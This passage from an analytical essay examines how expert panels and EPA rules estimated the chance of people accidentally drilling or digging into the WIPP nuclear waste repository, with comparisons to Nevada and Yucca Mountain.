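The resulting set, which Hora and colleagues called "potentially exhaustive", covers only combinations of the factors that the team chose. Religious belief was not among them, so no combination would lead anyone to Boston's cult. A combination also only lists conditions and does not explain why someone would see a warning and carry on. Washington B partly made up for this by considering catastrophes separately, as sudden events that could wipe out the memory of nuclear waste under almost any conditions.

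### What the teams had in common

None of the teams expected the United States to control the site for 10,000 years. Benford and colleagues pointed out that almost no political institution has lasted 1,000 years, although the Catholic Church has. They had also seen how quickly officials can lose interest. In a 1961 test called Gnome, the government exploded a nuclear device in the same salt, about six miles from WIPP. Less than thirty years later, the only sign of it was a small, weathered marker. Benford recalls that the marker had moved several metres, apparently because cattle had rubbed against it.

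The Boston and Southwest teams both imagined New Mexico leaving the United States to join Mexico or a Mexican successor state. Their agreement shouldn't count as independent support for the idea, because all the experts had heard the same briefing on the region's culture.

The teams also noticed that partial memory could be worse than none. People who know nothing about WIPP are unlikely to dig there, but knowing that important people once buried something at the site would give them a reason to. The Boston team judged an archaeological dig fifty times more likely if WIPP survived as a myth than if everyone had forgotten it, but it thought even a myth would deter some people from drilling. The effect of a half-remembered warning therefore depends on what the listener wants, which helps explain why two of the teams had doubts about markers.

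Complete records would not guarantee that people avoid the hazard either. The Washington A team observed that construction crews often hit gas pipelines today, despite detailed maps and plenty of signs, because the information doesn't reach the person digging in time. Even so, the team expected awareness of the hazard to remain high unless a catastrophe destroyed the markers and barriers.

Members of two teams raised a more basic doubt about the catastrophes. The Boston report argues that a disaster large enough to destroy all knowledge of WIPP in the next century or two would kill billions of people, and that the few deaths from a borehole would be trivial by comparison. Craig Kirkwood, who wrote the seesaw scenario for the Southwest team, saw the same problem in his own story, because a collapsing civilisation would leave reactors and nuclear weapons unattended. The objection is weaker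 if people gradually lose interest, which requires no disaster and which Gnome had already shown to be possible.

### A Canadian exercise without probabilities

Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization took a different approach in 2003, when it was comparing three ways of managing used reactor fuel: deep burial, storage at the reactors, and storage at one central site. It hired Global Business Network, a scenario consultancy, to lead a single team of 26 people. The consultancy's report, *Looking Forward to Learn* (2003), covered horizons of 25, 175, 500 and 10,000 years. The team wrote its fullest scenarios for 25 years, less detailed ones for later horizons, and only "what if" questions for 10,000 years.

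The team gave no probabilities for its scenarios, which were meant to show how well each way of managing the fuel would work under different conditions, for instance if a later society were too poor or too disorganised to look after a store. This avoided the false precision that had worried the Southwest team, and it limited the detail to what anyone could reasonably imagine. But it would not have been enough for WIPP, because the American standard required probabilities.

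## How the experts' judgments became intrusion probabilities

Because the American standard required probabilities, Hora and von Winterfeldt had to turn treasure hunters and seesaw civilisations into numbers. The simplest way is to ask each expert for the chance that somebody will break into WIPP within 10,000 years. They did ask two of the teams this, as a starting point and a check. For the figures themselves they used decomposition, which means splitting one hard probability question into several conditional ones and recombining the answers. When the parts are alternative futures, the calculation is

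P(intrusion) = Σ P(future) × P(intrusion given that future)

The sum includes every future on the team's list. An expert who can't say how likely intrusion is overall may still have a view on whether technology will collapse, and on whether people would dig at WIPP if it did. Splitting the question this way also makes it easier to see where two experts disagree.

The formula is correct only if the futures don't overlap and together cover everything that could happen. History is unlikely to meet both conditions. The Washington A team, for instance, expected history to move from one future to another, but Hora and colleagues left this out for simplicity.

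### The Southwest team's tree

Before the second meeting, the Southwest team had drawn its futures as a branching tree. First, the United States either loses control of the WIPP area at some point or keeps it throughout. In each case, technology then keeps increasing, declines for good, or follows the seesaw pattern of collapse and recovery. Each branch ends with someone either accidentally breaking into the repository or not. The team had also agreed provisional probabilities, which gave a total of about 4 per cent for accidental intrusion.

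At the meeting, the interviewer asked the four members separately for their own figures. They kept a joint figure of 0.999 for the loss of American control. Averaging their other answers gives three main branches:

- Increase: 0.999 × 0.475 × 0.02 = 0.0095
- Decline: 0.999 × 0.0875 × 0.113 = 0.0099
- Seesaw: 0.999 × 0.4375 × 0.138 = 0.0603

In each line, the second number is the chance of that pattern of technology, and the third is the chance of intrusion if that pattern occurs. The branches where American control survives together add only about 0.00005. The total is about 0.08, or 8 per cent, and three-quarters of it comes from the seesaw.

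As in the team's written scenarios, the danger is greatest when people forget the site and later regain the means to reach it. The team also gave an advancing society a 95 to 99 per cent chance of making the waste harmless, so this branch adds almost nothing to the expected harm.

The total doubled from 4 to 8 per cent mainly because of one team member. Hora and colleagues identified the members only by letter. The chance of intrusion calculated from each member's answers was 3.0 per cent for A, 4.6 for B, 4.1 for C and 22.2 for D. C had repeated the team's provisional figures for the three main branches. D gave higher probabilities than the others for the seesaw (0.6, against 0.35 to 0.4) and for intrusion if the seesaw happened (0.3, against 0.05 to 0.1). Without D, the average would have been 3.9 per cent. The provisional figures, which the team had agreed jointly, did not show this disagreement.

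D's answers also show a small problem with averaging. The mean of the four members' totals is 8.5 per cent, but multiplying the averaged branch probabilities gives 8.0 per cent. The second method ignores that D both expected a seesaw more than the other members did and thought it more dangerous. The difference hardly matters here, but it could in a longer tree.

Before any of this, the interviewer had asked each member to estimate the overall probability by intuition. The medians, values the members thought as likely to be too low as too high, were 5, 8.5, 4.1 and 20 per cent for A to D, quite close to the calculated figures. Hora and colleagues suggested that the members had already been thinking in terms of the tree and had done tentative calculations with it. If so, the two sets of figures were not independent, and their closeness is a weaker check on the calculations. The members were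 also much less certain than the medians suggest. D's range was 1 to 80 per cent, and the team's own report gave only a range, between 1 and 25 per cent.

### When a condition goes unstated

Washington A had no tree when it arrived, and one took shape during the questioning. Three members put the chance of intrusion somewhere between 30 and 50 per cent by intuition, and their detailed answers gave 37, 37 and 40 per cent. The fourth, also labelled D, said 7 per cent. His detailed answers, taking continuity, radical increase, discontinuity and the steady state in turn, gave

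0.3 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.715

which Hora and colleagues reported as 0.70. The same person had apparently given two answers to the same question, one ten times the other.

They were really answers to different questions. This member was the one who thought that guards could hold the site for centuries, and his 7 per cent allowed for them. When he went through the futures one by one, he assumed that there were no active controls. The team took it that nobody would break in while controls worked, so the figure that the formula needed for each future was

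P(intrusion) = P(no controls) × P(intrusion given no controls)

D had supplied only the last term. If the interviewer had asked only for the detailed answers, the most optimistic member of the team would have been recorded as the most pessimistic.

The missing condition may not explain the whole gap. D expected the chance of controls surviving to reach zero by year 2,000, which leaves 8,000 years without them. His three colleagues had each estimated the chance of intrusion after the first 200 years and spread it evenly over the rest of the period. Combining their estimates with D's weights for the four futures gives about an 18 per cent chance of intrusion after year 2,000, more than twice his 7 per cent. Perhaps he expected people to lose interest in the site earlier than his colleagues did. We cannot tell, because he was uncomfortable with questions about timing and left most of them unanswered.

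The other three members' answers did not quite fit together either. In the radical-increase future, they put the chance of intrusion in the first 200 years at 0.71 on average. They also said that effective information about WIPP would halve the risk. From their remarks, Hora and colleagues took the chance of having no active controls as 0.81, and the chance that information would be effective as 0.5. If x is the chance of intrusion when people have the information, then

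0.71 = 0.81 × (0.5 × x + 0.5 × 2x)

This makes x about 0.58, and the chance of intrusion without the information, 2x, about 1.17. A probability cannot exceed 1, and the published tree has 1.00 on that branch. The analysts may have misread some rather vague remarks, although they sent the results to the team for checking and received no corrections. One advantage of decomposition is that it can expose contradictions like this, which a single overall figure cannot. With the adjusted values, the team's tree gave a 23 per cent chance of intrusion in the first 200 years and 17 per cent in the remaining 9,800.

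### Why Sandia's authors left the teams' figures separate

The Boston team and Washington B gave rates for most kinds of intrusion, where the other two teams gave probabilities. To compare them, Hora and colleagues had to convert the rates. For oil and gas drilling, Boston started from the historical rate, equivalent to 83 boreholes per square mile in 10,000 years. It adjusted this for what people would know about WIPP and for the value of what lay underground. If WIPP survived only as a myth, for example, it multiplied the rate by 0.6. It expected drilling to stop after 300 years, by which time there would have been 0.86 boreholes per square mile on average. The repository covers about 0.2 square miles and only 22 per cent of that area holds waste, so the expected number of hits is

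0.86 × 0.2 × 0.22 = 0.038

If drillers choose places and times at random, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − e^(−0.038), or 3.7 per cent. Hora and colleagues put this figure in a table with the others. These are the main entries, each for the whole period:

| Team | Activity | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | Oil and gas drilling | 0.037 |
| Boston | Injection wells (three experts) | 0.011, 0.290, 0.823 |
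| Boston | Reopening WIPP for more waste | 0.492 |
| Boston | Dams | 0.990 |
| Southwest | Drilling and excavation | 0.069 |
| Southwest | Mining | 0.009 |
| Washington A | Resource exploration and extraction | 0.202 |
| Washington A | Machines and tunnelling | 0.158 |
| Washington B | Oil and gas drilling | 0.010 |
| Washington B | Archaeology and science | 0.030 |
| Washington B | Weather modification | 0.095 |

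The table gives the chances of different events. The 0.990 is the chance that somebody builds a dam, which Sandia did not expect to release anything. The 0.492 is the chance that somebody reopens WIPP. Boston thought only one reopening in a hundred would break into the old waste, and its figures imply about three reopenings on average, so the chance of a breach this way is nearer 3 per cent.

Washington A's figure for resource extraction is twenty times Washington B's figure for oil and gas drilling, even though these categories are the closest match. Part of the gap exists because Washington A included other resources, and part reflects real disagreement about how long people will want the resources under the site.

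The three Boston figures for injection wells, which people use to pump liquid waste underground, differ by a factor of 75. The team had run out of time to discuss these wells, so Sandia wrote to the four members afterwards. Three sent numbers without reasons, and the fourth was travelling. Hora and colleagues had less confidence in these figures than in the rest, and suspected the three members might have assumed that companies were already disposing of waste nearby. This may be the same kind of problem as Washington A's 7 and 70 per cent, but here the exchange was by letter, so nobody could ask a follow-up question.

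Hora and colleagues refused to combine the teams' probabilities because the teams had defined the types of intrusion differently. They also refused to add up different types of intrusion, and called a combined rate for dams and boreholes "meaningless", because the two would not release the same amount of material at the same time. They were right, because combined figures can mislead. For example, the four teams' main drilling figures happen to average 8 per cent, the same as the Southwest team's total, but this doesn't confirm that total, because the four figures run from 1 to 20 per cent and cover different activities.

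### The figures in the 1992 assessment

The computer model still required a drilling rate. Sandia National Laboratories' *Preliminary Performance Assessment for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, December 1992* (1992) was the first WIPP assessment to base that rate on the experts' judgments. Assessments before 1990 had used fixed, arbitrary probabilities, and the 1991 assessment relied on the guidance to the 1985 standard, which set a ceiling of 30 boreholes per square kilometre. Sandia's analysts called identifying the probability of intrusion "at best a qualitative task" and ran the model separately with the experts' judgments and with the 1985 guidance.

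In the version based on the guidance, the computer picked a drilling rate between zero and the ceiling and kept it constant for 10,000 years. For the other version, Hora wrote a procedure that turned the judgments of the Futures Panel and the marker panel into a rate that changed over time. Drilling was more likely in the early centuries because the experts expected exploration for oil and gas to end within 300 to 500 years, when the deposits would run out or the economy would no longer depend on them. Markers reduced the rate further. The analysts ran 70 sets of values for the uncertain quantities. The largest number of intrusions in any set was ten under the guidance and four under the experts' judgments.

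The analysts then drew exceedance curves for each drilling rate under several assumptions about how plutonium moves through the Culebra. The combination they thought most realistic used the experts' drilling rates and assumed that the rock would slow the plutonium physically and chemically. The average curve was then below the EPA's limits by more than a factor of ten. With the higher drilling rate, and with water carrying plutonium freely through open cracks, the average curve was still below the limits, but by less than a factor of ten. The average curve therefore stayed below the limits whichever drilling rate was used, although the safety margin changed. Sandia said that the work was too incomplete to judge compliance.

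The choice also affected how much the geology seemed to matter. The analysts found that with few boreholes, compliance might depend less on which account of the Culebra was correct. This follows from the model, but it means a weakly supported forecast about the oil industry could make a gap in knowledge about the rock look less urgent.

The Environmental Evaluation Group reviewed WIPP for New Mexico from 1978 to 2004. The DOE paid for the group but did not choose its staff or approve its reports, according to the Southwest Research and Information Center, an Albuquerque organisation that opposes WIPP's expansion. In *An appraisal of the 1992 preliminary performance assessment*, the group welcomed one part of Sandia's work, its testing of the open-crack account of the Culebra that the group had proposed.

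Neill (1995), in *Non-Conservative Assumptions in the 1992 Performance Assessment*, argued that Sandia had underestimated the total release by using "improperly elicited human intrusion probabilities". The experts' figures did lower the estimate, since the largest number of intrusions fell from ten to four. Hora and colleagues' own record gives some support to the complaint about procedure. They had collected one set of judgments by post without the reasons behind them, made a mistake in multiplying Washington B's answers, and had to guess at several of Washington A's. But much of the reduction came from the expectation that drilling for oil and gas would end within 500 years, and better interviewing would not have settled whether that was right.

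Neill also challenged Sandia's figures for how readily plutonium dissolves in brine, which came from another expert panel. Releases through the Culebra depend on both how many holes people drill and how much plutonium the brine carries, so if Sandia underestimated both, the errors would compound. The dispute about drilling mattered much less in practice after 1996, when the EPA set the drilling rate by rule.

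### Wells in the Nevada desert

In the same year, the DOE used elicitation again at the Nevada Test Site, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons and was burying low-level radioactive waste. *A Common-Sense Probabilistic Approach to Assessing Inadvertent Human Intrusion*, by Black, Hooten and colleagues, describes the method. Earlier assessments at the site had treated intrusion as certain. The DOE thought this unrealistic in a desert with less than 10 centimetres of rain a year and groundwater more than 200 metres down. It also wanted to know whether the site could take some more radioactive waste that was hard to place elsewhere.

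The organisers asked a narrower question than Sandia had. They considered only people who drill for water without knowing about the waste, and they assumed present-day technology and habits. To make up for this, the experts wanted a review every 25 years, with money set aside for it. The organisers also held a public workshop before the experts met. Attendees thought a town was plausible given Nevada's population growth, and the experts developed three community scenarios in addition to the lone homesteader that such assessments usually assumed.

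The experts then estimated how many wells people would drill in each scenario. If drillers scatter N wells at random over a basin of area A, and the waste covers an area a, the chance that at least one well hits it is

P = 1 − (1 − a/A)^N

or roughly N × a/A when the result is small. For isolated homesteads, the experts expected about 20 wells in 10,000 years, which gave a chance of about 0.03 per cent. A planned community in the same basin, such as a prison or a casino, gave about the same. If Las Vegas spread north into the basins, there would be about 300 wells in Frenchman Flat, one of the two disposal areas, and a chance of about 0.2 per cent. The last scenario was a town at nearby Jackass Flats, with commuters who live out in the basins and drill their own wells. The experts thought such towns would exist, on and off, for about half of the 10,000 years. That meant some 5,000 wells in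 Frenchman Flat and a chance of about 10 per cent.

*Assessing the Probability of Inadvertent Human Intrusion at the Nevada Test Site* (Black, Black and colleagues, 2001) added the four scenarios and reported about an 11 per cent chance of intrusion at Frenchman Flat. The figure for Yucca Flat, the other disposal area, was less than 1 per cent, because underground tests had left it full of craters and few people would want to live there. Almost all of the risk came from a scenario that the usual homesteader assumption would have missed. The organisers assumed a disposal area of two acres, and doubling it would roughly double the chance of intrusion.

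These figures apply only if nothing stops the drillers. The experts thought that official control and memory of the site would together last less than 500 years. They had more faith in a barrier they designed themselves after rejecting the existing designs. It was a steep mound about three metres high, covered or surrounded with large boulders so that nobody could set up a drilling rig on top. In the final calculation, Black and colleagues treated it as 90 per cent effective, which reduced the chance at Frenchman Flat to about 1 per cent. That reduction is as large as the difference between the two basins, and it depends on the panel's opinion of its own untested design.

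The Nevada experts worked as one panel. Small groups answered the questions in their own fields, and the other experts could object. This produced a clearer answer than Sandia's four teams did at WIPP, but the DOE could not see how far a second panel would have differed. The WIPP teams' figures for drilling differed by a factor of twenty.

### Which assumptions matter, and what nobody can check

Figures like these are most useful for finding out which assumptions affect the answer. If American control were certain to last for 10,000 years, the Southwest team's chance of intrusion would fall only from 8 per cent to about 5. It would fall to about 3 per cent if people in the seesaw future were no more likely to break in than people in the steady-increase future. This suggests that the expected loss of American control shaped the team's results less strongly than Hora and colleagues wrote. A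 planner who accepts the team's beliefs should therefore worry more about people who have regained the ability to drill but lost the records than about who governs New Mexico.

That conclusion holds only for the causes in the tree, because varying the numbers can't reveal the importance of a cause the experts left out. In Nevada, a calculation based on homesteaders alone would have come out about 300 times lower, and nothing in the arithmetic would have shown that the town was missing.

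The figures cannot serve as calibrated frequencies. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 8 per cent of the events they give an 8 per cent chance actually happen, and likewise for other percentages. Weather forecasters can check this because they make hundreds of forecasts and soon learn the results, but WIPP is a single site with one 10,000-year period to observe. Even the final result would settle very little. The Southwest team's lowest estimate of intrusion implies a 99 per cent chance that nobody breaks in, and its highest implies a 75 per cent chance, so 10,000 years without a break-in would favour the lowest estimate only slightly.

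## Replacing forecasts of society with assumptions set by rule

The EPA had to decide whether the repository was safe enough to open, regardless of how reliable the probabilities from Sandia's experts were. It set the main assumptions about future people in regulations, and the DOE had to use them whether or not anyone believed them.

### Three limits from 1985

The 1985 standard and its guidance had already let analysts ignore any event with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in 10,000 years, and any intrusion more severe than drilling. They also barred analysts from counting on active controls, such as guards and fences, beyond the first 100 years.

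The first limit is equivalent to a chance of about one in a hundred million each year, but analysts could get around it by dividing an event into narrower variants. If an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance over the period is split into twenty variants with a 1 in 20,000 chance each, every variant falls below the limit and the assessment omits the whole danger. EPA's *Criteria for the Certification and Re-Certification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (1996), the regulation that applied the standard to WIPP, closed this loophole by requiring analysts to define each event as broadly as possible before screening it. For example, to assess whether groundwater might dissolve the salt, they must use the chance of any type of dissolution anywhere in the Delaware Basin, the oil and gas region of New Mexico and Texas where WIPP lies. Someone still has to estimate that chance, so the limit is more useful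 for geological events than for human actions.

The other two limits don't depend on probabilities. The EPA treated drilling as the worst kind of intrusion, which removed the Boston team's tunnel and the Southwest team's mole miners from the calculation, however likely or harmful they might be. EPA's *Consideration of drilling events in performance assessments* (2006) states that, for WIPP, drilling for resources "is the most severe human intrusion scenario". This is a stipulation, since a machine tunnelling sideways through the rooms could presumably bring out more waste than a drill bit. The limit on active controls instead raises the estimated risk, since guards may well remain for longer than 100 years.

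### What the EPA fixed in 1996

A future-state assumption is a rule that requires analysts to treat future people as resembling present people in stated respects. The EPA adopted a broad one in 1996 because it had found "no acceptable methodology" for reliably predicting society, science or languages. The Research Council committee had reached much the same conclusion about Yucca Mountain the year before. The EPA thought scientists could make plausible predictions about rock, groundwater and climate, so the DOE has to let these change over the 10,000 years and keep everything else as it is today. For example, its analysis can include a wetter climate that raises the water table in the year 7000, but it must assume that people then drill as people do today.

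For drilling, the criteria set out a procedure:

1. Count the deep boreholes that people drilled in the Delaware Basin, for any resource, in the 100 years before the application. A borehole is deep if it goes down at least as far as the repository.
2. Apply this rate to the whole period, apart from any time when active controls are working, and scatter the boreholes at random in place and time.
3. Assume that drillers keep to present practice, including the width of the hole, the drilling fluid and the way they plug a hole before abandoning it.
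4. Assume that hitting the waste does not make anyone stop, clean up or stay away afterwards.

The fourth step is pessimistic because it implies that nobody learns from earlier accidents. The procedure is more lenient about what happens after drilling, since analysts can leave out whatever a company then does with the well, such as injecting fluid.

The EPA originally proposed to leave mining out as well, but changed its mind after members of the public pointed out that there is potash near the repository. The potash is shallower than the waste and not directly above it, so miners would not break into the rooms. But they could disturb the rock enough for water to flow up to 1,000 times more easily through the Culebra, the water-bearing layer above the salt.

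Mines near WIPP had covered about 1 per cent of the basin's area in the previous century. The criteria turn this into a 1 in 100 chance, in each century after closure, that miners extract all the known deposits within the controlled area at once. After that there is nothing left to mine. If guards prevent mining in the first century, the chance that it happens at some point in the other 99 is

1 − 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 0.63

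The agency admitted that it could not know which minerals people would want or what shape their mines would be. It called today's deposits "stand-ins" for the unknown ones, which makes clear that no one has to believe people will be mining potash in the year 9000.

The criteria left some room for expert judgment. The DOE could ask for a lower drilling rate on the grounds that markers and records would deter some drillers, but only for several hundred years, and it could never claim that they would deter everyone. The EPA accepted that no rigorous method exists for calculating this reduction, so the DOE would probably need another expert panel. Normally at least two-thirds of the panel's members must come from outside the DOE and its contractors, and the public must be able to present information to them. The DOE must also explain how the question the experts answered relates to how it uses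 their answers, which guards against the kind of mismatch that arose in the Washington A team's answers.

### From a drilling rate to a chance of intrusion

If boreholes fall at random in place and time, at a constant average rate, the number that hit the waste follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. The chance of at least one hit is

P(at least one) = 1 − exp(−rate × area × time)

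The rate in DOE's first application, in 1996, was 46.8 boreholes per square kilometre in 10,000 years. The repository's floor area can be estimated from the dimensions in DOE's *Planned Change Request for the use of Replacement Panels 11 and 12* (2024). A panel has seven rooms, each about 10 metres wide and 91 metres long, with 30 metres of salt between rooms and a passage as wide as a room along each end. Each panel therefore has about 0.0115 square kilometres of floor, and the ten panels in the original design have 0.115. The total is approximate because two of the ten were to consist of corridors with a different layout, but Hora and colleagues' figures for the repository give almost the same area, 0.114 square kilometres.

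With guards for the first century, drilling can happen during 99 per cent of the period. The expected number of hits is

46.8 × 0.115 × 0.99 ≈ 5.3

and the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−5.3) ≈ 0.995

Under the rule, people drill into WIPP about five times on average, and the chance that they never do is 1 in 200. There is an even chance that the first hit comes within about 1,300 years of the guards leaving. The Southwest team had put the chance of any accidental break-in at 8 per cent.

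The contrast with the Boston team is even greater. Its forecast for oil and gas was 0.86 boreholes per square mile, or about 0.33 per square kilometre, some 140 times lower than the EPA's rule gave. The gap breaks down into three factors:

1.5 × 33 × 2.9 ≈ 140

The factor of 1.5 arises because the rule counts deep boreholes for every resource across the whole basin, while the Boston team began with a historical rate for oil and gas equivalent to 32 boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years. The factor of 33 arises because the team expected drilling to stop after 300 years, while the rule assumes it continues for 10,000. The remaining factor of 2.9 comes from the team's reductions for what people would know about WIPP and for the value of what lay underground.

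Most of the gap comes from the different purposes of the two figures rather than from a disagreement about the oil industry. The Boston team was forecasting when people would stop drilling for oil and gas. The rule makes no allowance for either running out, which would be absurd as a forecast but makes more sense if today's oil wells, like the potash deposits, stand in for holes that people may drill for reasons nobody can name yet. The team's figure is the more believable prediction about oil and gas, but the EPA's is safer to design for.

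### The drilling rule against the record

The DOE recalculates the drilling rate every year. These figures come from DOE's *Waste Isolation Pilot Plant Delaware Basin Monitoring Annual Report* (2024), which covers the period up to August 2023:

| Year | Deep boreholes in the 100-year record | Rate per km² in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 10,804 | 46.8 |
| 2002 | 12,139 | 52.5 |
| 2004 | 12,531 | 54.2 |
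| 2014 | 17,937 | 77.6 |
| 2018 | 22,886 | 99.1 |
| 2020 | 28,669 | 124.1 |
| 2023 | 33,737 | 141.6 |

The official rate tripled in 27 years, and drilling increased by much more. As a forecast, the 1996 rate would have implied about 2,900 new deep boreholes in the basin by 2023. The count rose by about 22,900, nearly eight times as many. At that pace, 10,000 years of drilling would produce about 370 boreholes per square kilometre. The Washington A team's gas example, in which drilling around WIPP climbed to twice its historical rate, also looks low so far, although the team was considering a smaller area.

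The official rate lags behind current drilling because it is an average over a century. Each year the DOE adds the latest year's boreholes and drops those from the oldest year, when there were very few, so it expects the rate to keep rising for many years. Even if drilling stopped, the rate would stay high for decades.

Part of the lag arose because the DOE used to class a borehole as shallow until someone had recorded its depth, although most such boreholes later proved to be deep. In its 2022 decision on the DOE's 2019 recertification application, the EPA asked for a better method, and the DOE's revised formula now allows for these boreholes. Only 1,040 boreholes in the 2023 count, about 3 per cent, still lacked a recorded depth, so the new method explains little of the rise.

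At the 2023 rate, the expected number of hits on ten panels rises from 5.3 to about 16. The chance of at least one hit was already close to 100 per cent and hardly changes, so it is no longer a useful measure. The number of hits matters more because the standard adds up all releases over 10,000 years.

The area is changing too. The original estimate of ten panels assumed, too optimistically, that full containers would fill every stack. In July 2025 the EPA approved two more panels to replace space that the DOE had lost, mostly because of the 2014 accident. DOE's *Supplement Analysis for the Proposed Action* (2026) proposes another seven, for a total of 19. If all 19 held waste, they would cover about 0.22 square kilometres, and the 2023 rate would imply about 31 hits. But the legal limit on the volume of waste stays the same, so an average hole would strike less of it, and in the National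 Academies' formula for drill cuttings the area cancels out. Releases of brine are harder to judge. EPA's *Response to Comments* (2025) mentions several issues that the DOE would have to settle before the EPA could approve the seven panels.

### What counts as present practice

The assumption about drilling techniques is also out of date. The 1996 application described horizontal drilling as uncommon in the basin because the extra time it took made it expensive. In the year to August 2023, companies completed 29 wells in the nine townships around WIPP (each a block of land six miles square), and all 29 had a horizontal section. The DOE also cites an estimate that 95 per cent of rigs in the wider Permian Basin were drilling horizontally.

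This has a limited effect on WIPP because the horizontal sections are between 2.9 and 3.7 kilometres down, far below the waste. At the level of the repository, drillers used a 12¼-inch bit in 21 of the wells and a 9⅞-inch bit in the other eight, so the National Academies' assumption of 12 inches still looks reasonable. The assumption that boreholes fall at random has become more doubtful, because a company that can drill sideways has more choice about where to start. It could reach oil under a site from outside the boundary, or put several wells close together.

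A dispute over borehole plugs caused more trouble. In WIPP's model, nothing escapes through an abandoned borehole with a continuous plug through the salt, so the share of boreholes with such plugs affects the calculated releases. The rule requires the DOE to use the present share but doesn't specify where to measure it. In its 2014 application, the DOE used the New Mexico part of the Delaware Basin and got 4 per cent. In 2019 it switched to a smaller area with potash leases, where regulations generally require continuous plugs. This raised the figure to 40 per cent and considerably reduced the calculated releases.

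The EPA rejected the change. Officials often waive the requirement where there is no potash worth mining, and WIPP's rooms are in such a place. About 60 per cent of the boreholes that companies had plugged in the potash area since 1988 had no continuous plug. The agency reran the calculation with the old method. The release with a 1 in 10 chance of being exceeded rose from 0.069 to 0.079 of the allowance, against a limit of 1, and the release with a 1 in 1,000 chance rose from 0.75 to 0.90, against a limit of 10. In 2023 the DOE and the EPA settled on the nine townships around the site, where 262 of 1,512 plugged wells, or 17 per cent, have a solid plug through much of the salt.

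Three ways of drawing the boundary have produced 4, 40 and 17 per cent, although some of the difference comes from the dates of the counts. All three figures describe real boreholes and none is a forecast, but choosing between them still requires judging which boreholes the future ones will resemble, which is much like the question the EPA was trying to avoid.

The repository has stayed well within the limits throughout. When EPA approved the two replacement panels, it found that the average calculated releases remained below the limits even after it adjusted the DOE's assumptions (EPA 2025). For cuttings alone, the National Academies' hand calculation would allow more than three times even the drilling rate of the past few decades. The assumed drilling rate was badly wrong as a short-term forecast, but correcting it would not have changed the decision to open WIPP.

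### A single borehole at Yucca Mountain

For Yucca Mountain, the EPA's 2001 rule adopted the Research Council committee's test of a single, carelessly sealed borehole instead of using a drilling rate. The rule specified that someone drills the borehole while exploring for groundwater.

The two rules differ on when drillers intrude and whether it matters if they notice the waste. At Yucca Mountain, the DOE had to work out the earliest date when a container would be decayed enough for a crew to drill through it without noticing, so a stronger container postpones the assumed intrusion. At WIPP, the date is random, and it makes no difference whether the crew would notice the waste.

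Assuming a single borehole applies the same test to a site in an oil field as to one with nothing worth drilling for. This drawback matters less at a site with few known resources. Under the WIPP rule, drilling in the surrounding area makes the test harder to pass, which seems right for a repository in salt.

Both are stylised scenarios, in which analysts or regulators set the main features by convention because nobody can predict them. Nagra, which is responsible for disposing of Switzerland's radioactive waste, also used stylised drilling scenarios in 2025. Using more than one helps because the hole that does the most damage to one barrier may do little to another.

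### Whether a rule is better than a forecast

The best argument for a rule is that other people can check whether the DOE has followed it. The EPA could settle the dispute over plugs by checking well records and how often officials grant waivers. No such check could have settled Neill's dispute with Sandia over future drilling. A rule also makes it harder for a developer to choose convenient assumptions about the future. In 1992 Sandia published results for two sets of drilling rates, but a less careful developer might have shown only the results for the lower set.

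A rule still leaves the regulator some discretion. In 2021 the EPA told the DOE that panels in a new area would probably require a formal rulemaking, with a proposed decision for the public to comment on. In 2025 it approved two such panels without a rulemaking, over the objections of many commenters. The wording of the regulation did not decide the matter, but the EPA had fair reasons. It explained that a 1987 survey, which it had not known about in 2021, already covered the ground beneath the panels, and that the calculated releases had changed little. It had also taken public comments for more than nine months.

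The most common misuse of these rules is to treat them as forecasts, and even the people who write and apply them do this. The EPA said that nobody could reliably predict society, then called the past century's mining "a reasonable basis for predicting" future mining. WIPP's model calculates what would happen if people kept drilling at the average rate of the past hundred years, and its 99.5 per cent chance of intrusion is meaningful only under that assumption. Yet the DOE says the model "predicts the likelihood, frequency, and severity" of releases from drilling.

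The rule has worked in a changing world because the DOE updates the drilling rate with each application. The rate rose from 46.8 to 141.6 without anybody having to forecast the boom. These updates will stop when WIPP closes. The final count of boreholes will then have to serve for the remaining 10,000 years, and there is no reason to expect the year of closure to be more typical than 1996 was.

The rule also leaves out what worried the Southwest team most, repeated collapse and recovery. Under the future-state assumption, no society ever collapses or forgets anything. Defenders can answer that the high drilling rate covers this case in practice, because a repository that can withstand five or sixteen carelessly drilled boreholes can withstand one more from a recovering civilisation. This is a good answer for boreholes, but not for the Free State of Chihuahua's scavengers, because an engineer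 can't work out what an excavation would release from any number of boreholes.

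## The line between accidental and deliberate intrusion

The scavengers of the Free State of Chihuahua pose another problem for the rules. They know something is buried at the site and dig for it on purpose, but they don't know it is radioactive. The containment rule counts only inadvertent intrusion, and the usual definitions differ on how much an intruder must be unaware of for the intrusion to qualify.

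### What an intruder has to be ignorant of

Analysts in Sweden and Germany start from a definition in *Future Human Actions at Disposal Sites*, a 1995 report by the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), through which industrialised countries cooperate on nuclear power. Under this definition, an intrusion is inadvertent if people breach the repository or weaken its barriers because they don't know where it is, have forgotten what it is for, or don't know what their actions will cause. Deliberate intruders know about the waste and the consequences of disturbing it. The scavengers know where the repository is but don't know the danger, so they are inadvertent intruders.

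Hotzel and Wisbey (2016), in *Markers and Beyond*, compared several other definitions and found that they differ in detail. The International Commission on Radiological Protection calls an intruder deliberate if they are aware of "the nature of the facility". Another definition is based on society's knowledge instead of the intruder's. An intrusion is inadvertent only if society has lost both its awareness of the repository and its knowledge of the hazard, and deliberate if society still has both. Under this definition, the scavengers belong to neither class. Taken literally, it also classes a drilling crew as deliberate intruders if they hit the waste because nobody looked at a map that officials elsewhere still have.

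Hora and colleagues used a stricter test at WIPP. They wrote that an intrusion "is not strictly inadvertent" if the intruders have any knowledge of the site, so the scavengers' intrusion would not count as inadvertent.

Safety analysts usually leave such cases out because they do not clearly belong with the inadvertent ones, according to Hotzel and Wisbey. Doubt about the category therefore makes the assessment narrower, and there may be a good deal of doubt. The Boston team estimated how likely people were to have each of four levels of knowledge about WIPP, with separate figures for high, moderate and low technology. Weighting these by the team's probabilities for each level of technology gives the following chances, in per cent:

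| What people know | Years 100–300 | Years 300–3,000 | Years 3,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site and the hazard | 73 | 42 | 27 |
| The site but not the hazard | 8 | 20 | 13 |
| Only a myth | 6 | 16 | 20 |
| Nothing | 13 | 23 | 39 |

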